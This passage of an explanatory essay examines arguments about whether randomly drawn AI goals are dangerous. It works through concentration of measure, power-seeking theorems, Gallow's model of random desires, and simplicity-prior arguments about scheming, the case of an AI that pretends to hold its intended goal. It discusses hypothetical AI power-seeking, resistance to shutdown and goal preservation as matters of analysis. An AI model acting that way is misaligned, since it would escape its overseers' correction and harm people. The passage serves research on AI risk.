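In the shifted-mean example, the two distributions are almost identical in any single coordinate. The bell curves with means 0 and 0.05 share 98% of their area, so someone who sees one number and guesses which curve it came from will be right 51% of the time at best. For whole draws of 10,000 numbers, the overlap is 1.2% and the best guess is right 99.4% of the time. The centres differ by 0.05 in every coordinate, so they are $0.05 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5$ apart, while each distribution has a standard deviation of only 1 along the line between them. With a million coordinates, the centres are 50 apart.

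A difference in spread has the same effect. Bell curves with standard deviations 1 and 1.1 overlap by about 95% in one dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, draws from the first lie in a thin shell of radius 100 and draws from the second in a thin shell of radius 110. Within each shell, the distance from the center has a standard deviation below 0.8. A draw from either distribution has a probability of around $10^{-11}$ of landing on the wrong side of a boundary at a radius of about 104.8. As the number of dimensions $n$ grows, the gap between the shells widens in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, but the shells don't get thicker.

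Relative entropy measures how far apart two distributions are in this sense. For distributions $Q$ and $P$ with densities $q$ and $p$, it is the average log-ratio of the densities over draws from $Q$:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

If the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the log-ratio for a whole draw is a sum of $n$ terms with the same average. The relative entropy is therefore $n$ times its value for one coordinate. When the mean of a standard Gaussian coordinate shifts by $\delta$, that value is $\delta^2/2$, or 0.00125 for our shift of 0.05. The total is 12.5 for 10,000 coordinates and 1,250 for a million. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical draw from the shifted distribution is about $e^{12.5}$, or 270,000, times as probable under that distribution as under the original.

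Two researchers could agree to within 0.05 about every coordinate of a goal and still have priors that put their mass on almost completely different goals. One could calculate that 99.4% of goals are dangerous and the other that 0.6% are, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Asking which prior is right raises the problem behind Bertrand's paradox, in which different readings of "at random" give different answers.

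### What the rare draws look like

Of the 10,000-coordinate goals, 0.6% are dangerous even when the coordinate mean is 0. Sanov's theorem implies that these goals differ from typical ones about as little as a dangerous goal can, rather than each having a few extreme coordinates.

The theorem is about the shares of coordinates that take each value, which make up a distribution of their own. Let $A$ be a set of such distributions that is untypical of $P$, the distribution from which the coordinates really come. Then, for large $n$, the probability that a draw falls in $A$ is roughly

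$$\Pr(A) \approx e^{-n D(Q^*\|P)}$$

where $Q^*$ is the member of $A$ with the smallest relative entropy to $P$. Members of $A$ that are further from $P$ are exponentially rarer still, so they hardly count. If there is a single closest member, then a draw that lands in $A$ almost certainly has shares close to $Q^*$, as *Conditioning by rare sources* explains. A stronger result, the Gibbs conditioning principle, is that given the rare event, the coordinates behave much as if they were independent draws from $Q^*$. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) traces it to the origins of statistical mechanics.

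Suppose 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time give at least 200 tails. Among distributions with at least 20% tails, the one closest to the true distribution has exactly 20%. Sanov's theorem therefore gives an estimate of $e^{-44.4}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, for the probability of such a run. The true value is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$. The estimate is off because the theorem only gets the exponential rate right. Such a run would look like an ordinary run from an 80/20 coin, and would have between 200 and 204 tails with 98% probability.

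*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) uses the example of an average that must be at least some value $\alpha$. For Gaussian coordinates with mean 0, $Q^*$ is then the same bell curve shifted to have mean $\alpha$. The rare dangerous goals in our example are therefore slightly bad in a great many respects. Their average score is only just above the danger threshold of 0.025, at 0.028 with 10,000 coordinates and 0.02504 with a million.

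Without a single closest member, one distribution may not describe all the rare draws. For example, if a goal counted as dangerous when its mean was above 0.025 or below −0.025, the two cases would be equally close to $P$. Half of the rare draws would then be slightly high and half slightly low.

### Dangerous neighbours

Concentration can also be a statement about regions, without mentioning a score. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, takes any region $A$ that has at least half the probability and widens it to include every point within a distance $t$. For the standard Gaussian, the widened region $A_t$ satisfies

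$$\Pr(A_t) \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t^2/2}$$

At $t = 5$, this leaves out at most two draws in a million. So if half of all goals are dangerous, nearly every benign goal is within 5 of a dangerous one, even though two random goals are about 141 apart when $n = 10{,}000$. The benign region also has half the probability, so nearly every dangerous goal is within 5 of a benign one.

This follows, up to the exact constants, from concentration of Lipschitz functions. The distance from a point to the region $A$ is itself a score with $L = 1$, because a step of length $d$ can't change it by more than $d$. The score therefore barely varies across draws, and since it is zero for at least half of them, it must be small for nearly all of them.

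The converse also holds. If $A$ contains all the draws that score at or below the median, then every point within $t$ of $A$ scores at most $Lt$ above the median. Nearly all draws are within a few units of $A$, so hardly any score much higher than the median. Talagrand works with regions because they require less structure than functions.

The figures of 5 and 141 are compatible because 5 is the distance to the nearest point of an enormous region, while 141 is the distance to one particular draw. For example, if a goal is dangerous whenever its mean is above zero, adding slightly more than 0.01 to every coordinate of a benign goal with a mean of −0.01 makes it dangerous, and the length of that move is only about 1.

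A region with much less than half the probability has a large neighbourhood too. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $a$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Talagrand also states, is that

$$\Pr(A) = \Phi(a) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Pr(A_t) \ge \Phi(a + t)$$

If 0.6% of goals are dangerous, then $a = -2.5$, and at least $\Phi(2.5)$, or 99.4%, of all goals are within 5 of a dangerous one. These percentages are the same as in the shifted-mean example, where adding 0.05 to all 10,000 coordinates is also a move of length 5. They match exactly because, of all regions containing 0.6% of goals, a region on one side of a flat boundary has the smallest share of goals within 5 of it.

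If only one goal in a million is dangerous, 99% of goals are within 7.1 of a dangerous one. If the share is $10^{-100}$, the distance is 23.6, still far less than 141.

However, being a short distance from danger doesn't make reaching it likely. From a typical benign goal, a step of length 5 straight towards the boundary raises the mean by 0.05. A step of the same length in a random direction changes it by about 0.0005, because nearly all of the movement is sideways. The inequality doesn't show whether a change to a system is more like the aimed step or the random one. It also applies equally to any property with the same share, including harmless ones.

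### When draws are not all alike

According to the Abel Prize explainer, a sum concentrates when its variables are "sufficiently independent", and in high dimensions even a weak dependence can prevent this. Suppose one shared factor, such as a general indifference to people, accounts for 1% of the variance of each coordinate in the goal example. The rest of the variation averages out over 10,000 coordinates, but the shared factor doesn't, so the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. With a coordinate mean of 0, 40% of goals are dangerous, and with a coordinate mean of 0.05, 60% are. Going to a million coordinates barely changes either figure, because the shared factor keeps the mean about as variable as an average of 100 independent coordinates.

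Even if a shared factor accounts for only 0.01% of each coordinate's variance, a million coordinates average out no better than 10,000 independent ones. With a coordinate mean of 0, the dangerous share is then 0.6%, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-138}$ under independence. Probabilities that small are only as reliable as the assumption of exact independence, and it's hard to see how anyone could justify that assumption for the parts of a goal or the weights of a trained network.

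Dependence affects some scores more than others. In the Tel Aviv notes, if the coordinates are jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance at most 1, the largest coordinate varies no more than a single draw from a standard bell curve, however strong the correlations are. This limit doesn't apply to the distance from the centre, so a strong shared factor can keep the draws from falling in a thin shell. *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) studies concentration for dependent coordinates with two possible values.

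Uncertainty about the distribution works like a shared factor. Suppose somebody thinks the coordinate mean is equally likely to be 0 or 0.05, so their prior over goals is a mixture of the two Gaussians. Then 50% of draws from the prior are dangerous, whether there are 10,000 coordinates or a million. The average score is 0.025, but with a million coordinates practically no draw scores near that. The person assigns 50% because they can't tell whether nearly all goals are dangerous or nearly none are. If several AI systems got their goals independently from the real distribution, they would almost certainly all be dangerous or all be benign.

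Concentration is also weak when a score depends mainly on a few coordinates. If one coordinate out of 10,000 gets half the weight in an average and the others share the rest equally, $L$ is about 0.5. The concentration inequality still holds, but the threshold of 0.025 is only a tiny fraction of $L$ away from the average. The dangerous share is 48% for a coordinate mean of 0 and 52% for a mean of 0.05. If most of the numbers in a description of a goal hardly affect how bad the goal would be, then how many there are is a poor guide to whether random draws will come out nearly all alike.

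Heavy tails cause a different problem. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails fall so slowly that it has no mean. The average of a million independent Cauchy numbers has the same distribution as one of them. If the coordinates in the example were Cauchy, the dangerous share would be 49% with coordinates centred on 0 and 51% with coordinates centred on 0.05, in any number of dimensions. *Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality, Part I* (2018) has a separate theorem for coordinates whose density falls off as a power of their size.

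When heavy-tailed coordinates have finite variance, their mean still concentrates, though perhaps much more slowly. With 10,000 coordinates of unit variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 16% of draws are more than 0.025 from the average. With a million, the bound falls to 0.16%. A very high total usually comes from one enormous coordinate, rather than from the slight shift in every coordinate that produces it in the Gaussian case.

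Finally, the score may jump between nearby goals. For example, if a goal counts as dangerous when an odd number of its coordinates are positive, then exactly half of all goals are dangerous in every dimension, because flipping the sign of any one coordinate reverses the label. With 10,000 coordinates, the nearest goal with the opposite label is typically about 0.0001 away. No finite $L$ bounds how fast such a score changes, so the concentration inequality doesn't apply.

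Some arguments about AI goals involve sudden jumps in outcome. In Yudkowsky and Soares's novelty example, changing one coordinate turns a very good outcome into a terrible one. If outcomes are that sensitive, the dangerous share could still be close to 100%, just as the margin takes up nearly all of the 1,000-dimensional cube. But that share would have to be calculated from the chance of failure in each coordinate, not from a smooth average score.

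## Are almost all randomly drawn goals dangerous?

The share of random goals that are dangerous depends on how a random goal is defined. Writers on AI risk have modelled goals as directions, lists of requirements and numbers attached to outcomes. The dangerous share can be close to zero in one model and close to 100% in another.

### Goals as random directions

In the first model, the world has $n$ measurable features and an agent gives each one a weight, positive or negative. To value a change in the world, it multiplies the change in every feature by that feature's weight and adds up the results. Human interests have a list of weights too. If $g$ is the agent's list and $h$ is the human one, the cosine of the angle between them measures how far they agree:

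$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot h}{|g|\,|h|}$$

A cosine of 1 means full agreement, −1 means full opposition, and 0 means that the lists are at right angles, or orthogonal.

Suppose every weight in $g$ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. Then $g \cdot h/|h|$ also follows a standard bell curve, and $|g|$ is about $\sqrt{n}$ because of the thin shell. The cosine is the ratio of the two, so it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With two features, 94% of random goals have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. With 100 features, 32% do. With 10,000 features, the fraction is about $10^{-23}$, because 0.1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. With that many features, about 99.7% of random goals are within 1.7 degrees of a right angle to human interests.

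In this model, a random goal is typically almost unrelated to human welfare. An agent that pushes the world some distance toward such a goal typically changes human welfare by around 1% of what the same push could achieve if aimed at welfare directly. The change is as likely to be an improvement as a harm, and strongly hostile goals are exactly as rare as strongly friendly ones.

This relies on weights that are symmetric around zero. If both the human's and the agent's weights came from a bell curve centred on 0.5, nearly every pair of lists would have a cosine close to 0.2. Gyges argues that real AI goals share a lot with human ones, because developers' optimisation targets mostly come from human data and concerns. The angle also depends on units. The lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if we measure the first feature in units three times as large, its weights triple and the cosine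 becomes 0.8.

### What turns indifference into danger

Near-orthogonality implies danger only with a further premise, usually about resources. Suppose the available resources can move the world a total distance $R$ from a state that is worth nothing to anyone, and people have been spending all of them on human interests. Human value is then $R$. If an AI takes all the resources and spends them on a random goal, human value becomes $R\cos\theta$, which for 10,000 features is between $-0.02R$ and $0.02R$ in about 95% of draws.

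Now suppose the AI has equally large resources of its own and leaves the human ones alone. Human value stays within 2% of $R$ in the same 95% of draws. With the same distribution over goals, this change in assumption makes nearly every random goal harmless instead of ruinous.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the resource premise, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even an AI that only wants to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a simpler example. If one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes, red cubes could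 satisfy both, but they are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy.

The premise doesn't hold for every goal. Grace points out that somebody who mostly cares about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better. In Gallow's example, an AI only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery.

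The agent also has to optimise hard enough to go after resources it doesn't strictly need. Grace imagines an AI that consists of a huge number of "if X then Y" reflexes and reliably tidies a house. Such a system tends to make the house tidy, but it wouldn't look for new and strange ways to do it.

### A hundred requirements

A second model treats a good goal as one that satisfies a list of requirements, such as caring about freedom, about novelty and about whether anyone is conscious. If there are 100 requirements and a random goal meets each one with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, it meets all of them with probability

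$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.000027$$

or about 3 times in 100,000. For a 90% chance of meeting them all, each requirement would need a probability of about 99.9%.

But the requirements may not be independent. Suppose a single common cause, such as whether training made the AI care about what people want, decides all 100 at once. If training succeeds at this 90% of the time, each requirement has a 90% chance of being met, and so does the whole list. In an intermediate case, training goes well half the time and gives each requirement a 99.9% chance, and otherwise gives each an 80.1% chance. The average for each requirement is still 90%, but the chance of meeting all 100 is about 45%.

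If a good goal has to meet a hundred separate requirements, and each has a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is zero if in every case at least one of them fails. Someone who argues from the number of requirements therefore also needs to say how the failures are related.

### Is value fragile?

The requirements model also assumes that missing one requirement is as bad as missing them all. Yudkowsky defends something close to this in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, where he claims that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Besides an AI that lacks only our dislike of repetition, he describes one that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they refer to anything. It feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either. Another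 AI has every human value except the value of subjective experience, and it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (He admits that he doesn't know whether this last one is possible.)

Yudkowsky thinks that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. He also argues that a missing value wouldn't come back by itself. For example, an efficient agent explores for a while and then keeps exploiting the best option it has found, so most maximisers wouldn't develop the human wish for a steady supply of novelty as a means to their goals.

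Grace replies that these examples show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which implies little about smaller errors. A human face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face either, but AI systems that learn faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and she thinks somebody writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom in the same way. She expects a system trained on a lot of data about human values to be slightly wrong in many places instead.

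A small model shows how both of them could be right. Suppose there are 100 goods and a fixed budget to divide among them. Human value is the geometric mean of the amounts (multiply all 100 together and take the hundredth root), so it is zero if any good is missing and highest when the budget is divided equally. An AI controls the budget and maximises a weighted geometric mean, with its own weights on the goods. It will divide the budget in proportion to those weights.

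| The AI's weights | Human value, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|
| Half are 10% too high, half are 10% too low | 99.5% |
| Half are 50% too high, half are 50% too low | 87% |
| One is a hundredth of the right size, the rest are right | 96% |
| One is zero, the rest are right | 0 |

Large errors in every weight reduce human value by only 13%, but giving a single good zero weight reduces it to nothing. The loss is smaller if the AI produces the forgotten good by accident. One reply in the discussion of *On the fragility of values* notes that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is maximising it. If by-products supplied 1% of an equal share of the forgotten good, human value would return to about 96%.

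The same post gives a case in which an added error is harmless. Suppose an AI maximises $U + W$, where $U$ is what people value and $W$ is something alien that ranges from 0 to 1. The AI can't lose more than 1 unit of $U$ compared with the best option, because $W$ could never make up for a larger loss. If 1 unit is a small loss, the result is a good world.

One weakness of Grace's comparison with faces is that a face generator and a maximiser use what they have learned differently. The generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for the outcome that scores highest on its learned measure of value, and that outcome may be very unlike the examples it learned from. Suppose the measure is accurate except for one outcome in a billion, which is worthless but gets an extremely high score. A system that draws a few thousand outcomes at random will almost certainly miss these errors,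 but a system that searches a trillion outcomes for the best score will find about a thousand of them and pick one. An AI might also understand human values and still be motivated by something else. Grace accepts that training could accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, and whose real goal could be almost anything.

### What "most reward functions" means

The best-known theorems about random goals are about power, so they bear directly on the resource premise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

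"Most" has an unusual meaning in their theorems. They take a reward function $R$ and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, a collection they call the orbit of $R$. Each member of the orbit then gets one vote. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ record whether each of two options is optimal, the first option is at least as good for most reward functions when

$$\#\{R' : f_1(R') > f_2(R')\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : f_1(R') < f_2(R')\}$$

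where $R'$ runs over the orbit, and the inequality has to hold for the orbit of every reward function. (The full definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which they permute in the same way.)

For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of three lasting outcomes, called Off, A and B. Going left leads to Off, where it stays forever. Going right lets it choose between A and B. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the final outcome counts. If the three rewards are 5, 2 and 1, the orbit has six members:

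| Reward for Off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | Right |

Four of the six reward functions favour avoiding Off, and any other three distinct rewards would give the same split. If Off is the best outcome under a reward function, swapping the rewards of Off and A gives one under which A is best. This pairs each reward function that favours Off with a different one that favours A, and the remaining reward functions, which favour B, also favour avoiding Off.

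Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

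They also define power, as the average value an agent could get from a state if it pursued each of many possible goals optimally:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in the state, which the agent can't affect. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a free choice between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such draws averages 2/3.

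This definition of power doesn't by itself imply that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, the higher-power state is a detour on the way to what the agent wants.

### From the theorem to a forecast

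The share of permutations that favor an action isn't the probability that an agent will take it. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that they count every member of an orbit equally, and that some members may be more likely to occur in practice. Developers usually try to specify a good reward function. If a developer picks the first row of the table 95% of the time, the agent will go left at least 95% of the time, even though only two of the six permutations favor going left.

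The vote also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Suppose that Off is split into two outcomes, one with the machine's warning light on and one with it off, and that the agent can choose between them after going left. Each side now has two lasting outcomes, and the vote is a tie when the rewards are distinct. The modeller could justify counting the two Off outcomes as one by saying that the reward never depends on the light, but this is an assumption about goals.

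The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes similar results for "different rationalities", so the results may not require exact optimisation. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that an agent would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they acknowledged that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's power-seeking disempowers another. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges, and Turner has since criticised counting arguments about AI.

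### Desires drawn at random

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he names Sia, has desires drawn at random, and then asks what she would rationally do. He describes her desires by a function $D$ that gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds she wants more. There are finitely many worlds. Her desires count as "sampled randomly" if four conditions hold:

- The number for each world has a continuous distribution, so no particular value has a positive probability.
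- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each number's distribution is symmetric around that common expectation.
- The numbers for different worlds are independent.

He mostly considers "grand world" decisions, in which a world includes the choice Sia made, so she can care about the choice itself as well as its results. The reward functions of Turner and colleagues depend only on states.

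Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of $D$ over the worlds the act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour act $A$ over act $B$ as the reverse, even if $A$ is "acquire resources" and $B$ is "don't". The difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent numbers, each symmetric around the same value, so the difference is symmetric around zero.

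With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. If the desires for all worlds follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of $A$ has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and gets smaller as the act spreads its probability over more worlds. An act with a more variable expected utility is more likely to be the best of the menu (and also the worst), so Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

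The bias is modest. When one act has a certain result and each of two others is a coin toss between two worlds, Sia chooses the first 36.6% of the time and each of the others 31.7% of the time. Gallow doubts that the bias favours acquiring resources or technology, since the results of doing so may be hard to predict.

He finds a second bias when Sia makes several choices in a row. In his "Take or Wait" example, she sees one prize a day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are three prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so the probability that she waits on the first day is two in three. This has the same structure as the Off, A and B example, with the first prize in place of Off.

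Gallow disagrees with the usual interpretation of this bias, because more choices don't necessarily bring more safety or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives roulette, she faces the same decision again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things equal, random desires make her more likely to play.

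The third bias is towards keeping her current desires. Say Sia can choose between $a$ and $b$, or first change her desires so that she will definitely choose $a$. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two worlds, and changing them gives her a third world. If the values of all three have the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three. But Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

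Gallow concludes that it is mostly false that most goals lead to self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. He thinks the biases he identifies give at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would probably cause an existential catastrophe. By comparison, he notes that people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to say either.

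Gallow's results aren't reassuring, though. He proves that in a grand world decision with $k$ acts, random desires lead Sia to choose any given act with probability at least $1/2^{k-1}$. If one of three available acts would be catastrophic for people, she chooses it at least 25% of the time. With 100 acts that leave the same amount to chance, she chooses each with probability 1%, so the proportion of goals that lead to catastrophe equals the proportion of acts that are catastrophic. Gallow has no distribution over the decisions a superintelligence would face, so he can't estimate how large that proportion would typically be.

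Independence between worlds is the most questionable of the four conditions. An agent that wants paperclips ranks worlds by the number of paperclips in them, so its attitude to one world is strong evidence of its attitude to similar ones. Goals with that much structure have almost no probability in Gallow's model, although they are the goals that Bostrom and Yudkowsky usually discuss. A prior that favours simple goals would give them far more probability. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the part of his argument to object to was his way of spreading probabilities over desires, and asked which distribution his critics would use instead.

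### The same budget with different random goals

The models differ in their probability distribution over goals, how values combine, and how hard the agent optimises. The budget for 100 goods illustrates how much each of these assumptions matters, because a few changes to them can make a random goal harmless or disastrous.

Whether most random goals are dangerous depends on the probability measure used to draw them. Suppose the AI maximises a weighted geometric mean, as before, and every way of dividing the weight budget among the goods is equally likely. Human value is then about 56% of the best possible, usually within 5 points. Now suppose instead that each good has an independent 10% chance of getting a weight of exactly zero. The AI gives all 100 goods a positive weight in only about 3 cases in 100,000, and human value is zero in the rest. If people could accept no less than 50%, a typical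 random goal is safe under the first measure, but almost none is safe under the second. If the limit were 60%, a typical goal would be unsafe under the first measure too.

The way values combine can matter even when every one of the AI's weights is within 10% of the right one. If the AI adds up the amounts instead of taking their geometric mean, it will spend the entire budget on the good with the highest weight, and human value will be zero. But if people also cared only about the total amount, they would lose nothing from the same behaviour.

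That zero also depends on the AI optimising as hard as it can. If it starts from an equal division and moves only 10% of the budget to its favourite good, human value is still 92% of the best possible. Moving half the budget lowers it to 52%, and moving 99% lowers it to about 1%.

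## Should we expect the simplest goal or a typical one?

Some writers expect training to favour simple goals, so they model an AI's goals with a simplicity prior rather than as uniform or bell-curve draws. This prior assigns a goal less probability the longer its shortest description is. Two arguments about scheming are easy to confuse under it. One concerns the mode, the single most probable goal, and claims that the simplest goal that does well in training belongs to a schemer. The other concerns probability mass, and claims that schemers' goals are so numerous that together they are more probable than all the rest.

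The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes both arguments in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a 2022 talk. ("Deceptive alignment" is another name for scheming.) He compares an AI developer to a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, and Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, follows it only because he is afraid of hell. Hubinger first argues that there are far more possible Pascals than Luthers or Jesuses, because a Pascal can care about anything. He then compares the simplest goal in each class, because he thinks this approximates the whole class "pretty well" under a simplicity prior.

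### Counting goals by length

The usual simplicity prior gives a goal with a description of $l$ bits a weight of $2^{-l}$. This is the probability of producing that description by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* similarly argues that choosing program code uniformly at random already favours simple results, without a separate assumption that the world is simple.

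Suppose the simplest goal that fits the training data has a length of 100 bits, and the number of fitting goals with $m$ extra bits is $2^{gm}$, where $g$ is a growth rate. (These counts are rarely whole numbers, so treat them as averages.) The combined weight of the goals with $m$ extra bits is

$$2^{gm} \times 2^{-(100+m)} = 2^{-100} \times 2^{-(1-g)m}$$

Adding this up over all $m$ gives a geometric series, and the simplest goal's share of the total is

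$$1 - 2^{-(1-g)}$$

With $g = 0.9$, the simplest goal has about 7% of the probability. No other goal is as probable, but the rest combined are 14 times as probable as the simplest. For example, each goal with 10 extra bits is only 1/1,024 as probable as the simplest, but there are 512 of them, so together they are half as probable. Goals with $k$ or more extra bits have a $2^{-(1-g)k}$ share of the total probability, so those with 10 or more have half of it.

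| Growth rate $g$ | Share of the simplest goal | Half the mass has at least this many extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 100 |

Grouping goals by length has a milder effect than grouping the biased coin's sequences by their number of heads, which moved the mode from 1,000 heads to 900. The combined weight of the goals at each length shrinks with every extra bit, so zero is still the most probable number of extra bits, though not a very probable one.

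The growth rate $g$ has to stay below 1 for the weights to form a probability distribution. If $g = 1$, the number of goals doubles with each extra bit while the weight of each goal halves, so every length contributes the same $2^{-100}$ and the total is infinite. The count can still double over a limited range of lengths. If it doubled with each bit up to 1,000 extra bits and no goals were longer than that, the simplest goal would have about 0.1% of the probability, and a typical draw would have around 500 extra bits.

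### Two kinds of learner

Whether we should expect the simplest goal or a typical one depends on how training uses the prior. If training always returns the simplest goal that fits the data, it produces the 100-bit goal in every run, for any $g$. If it instead samples from the fitting goals in proportion to their weights, it produces the 100-bit goal in 7% of runs when $g = 0.9$. Two such runs give the same goal less than 1% of the time, and it takes ten runs to have an even chance of seeing the simplest goal.

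Some learners fall between these two, and others favour simplicity less strongly than either. If each extra bit divided a goal's weight by 4 instead of 2, the simplest goal's share would rise from 7% to 53%. If each bit divided it by only 1.5, the number of goals would grow faster than their weights fell, and most of the probability would be on the most complicated goals the network could hold. Training can therefore favour the simpler of any two goals even though simple goals are improbable as a group.

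### Winning on mass with a worse best member

Suppose the simplest schemer goal takes 100 bits and the number of schemer goals grows by a factor of 2^0.5 with each added bit, while the simplest non-schemer goal takes 102 bits and the number of non-schemer goals grows by a factor of 2^0.95. The simplest schemer goal is then four times as probable as the simplest non-schemer goal. But all schemer goals together are only 3.4 times as probable as the simplest one, while all non-schemer goals together are 29 times as probable as the simplest of them. A learner that samples goals by probability would therefore produce a non-schemer 68% of the time, even though a learner that returns the simplest fit would always produce a schemer.

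Swapping the labels gives the opposite result with the same arithmetic. The swapped version better fits the usual intuition that nearly any long-term goal can motivate scheming, which suggests a high growth rate for schemers. But a non-schemer's goal can also have details that make no difference in training. For example, a non-schemer might want gold coins in the current task and also have a preference about a situation that never comes up in training. Nobody has measured either growth rate, and the result can depend on small differences between them.

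Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, proves that, on a logarithmic scale, the simplest objects in a set can't have negligible probability compared with the complicated ones combined. The only exceptions are sets that no real process could generate. Measured in bits, the total weight of a set and the weight of its simplest member differ by at most the information that the set contains about the halting problem (the problem of telling which programs eventually stop, which no program can solve in general), plus some smaller terms. Epstein and Levin (2011) had presented the theorem in an earlier preprint, *Sets Have Simple Members*.

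*Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) describes an exception, the set of $n$-bit strings that have no description much shorter than $n$ bits. Each string has a weight of only about $2^{-n}$, but the set contains most $n$-bit strings, so their combined weight is large. Identifying exactly those strings would require solving the halting problem.

Hubinger's approximation is therefore reasonable if the simplest goal in one class is hundreds of bits simpler than the simplest in the other, but unreliable when the two are close. Even with $g = 0.99$, where the simplest goal has only 0.7% of its class's mass, the whole class is only as probable as a single goal about 7 bits simpler. That is a small error in a description length, but a factor of 145 in probability. In the example with 100 and 102 bits, the greater number of non-schemer goals could overcome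 a schemer lead of up to about 3 bits. If the simplest non-schemer goal had 104 bits, non-schemers would have 35% of the mass instead of 68%. Levin's theorem can't be used to decide such close cases, because it leaves its constants unspecified.

### How large Carlsmith takes the differences to be

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (section 4.3 of his report on scheming), Carlsmith warns against confusing a simple class with a simple member. People sometimes call a hypothesis "simple" when they only mean that it has a high prior probability, which he calls "trivial simplicity". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more suspects. "Training produces a schemer" could be simple in the same way even if no individual schemer has a simple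 goal. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is strongest when it doesn't appeal to simplicity.

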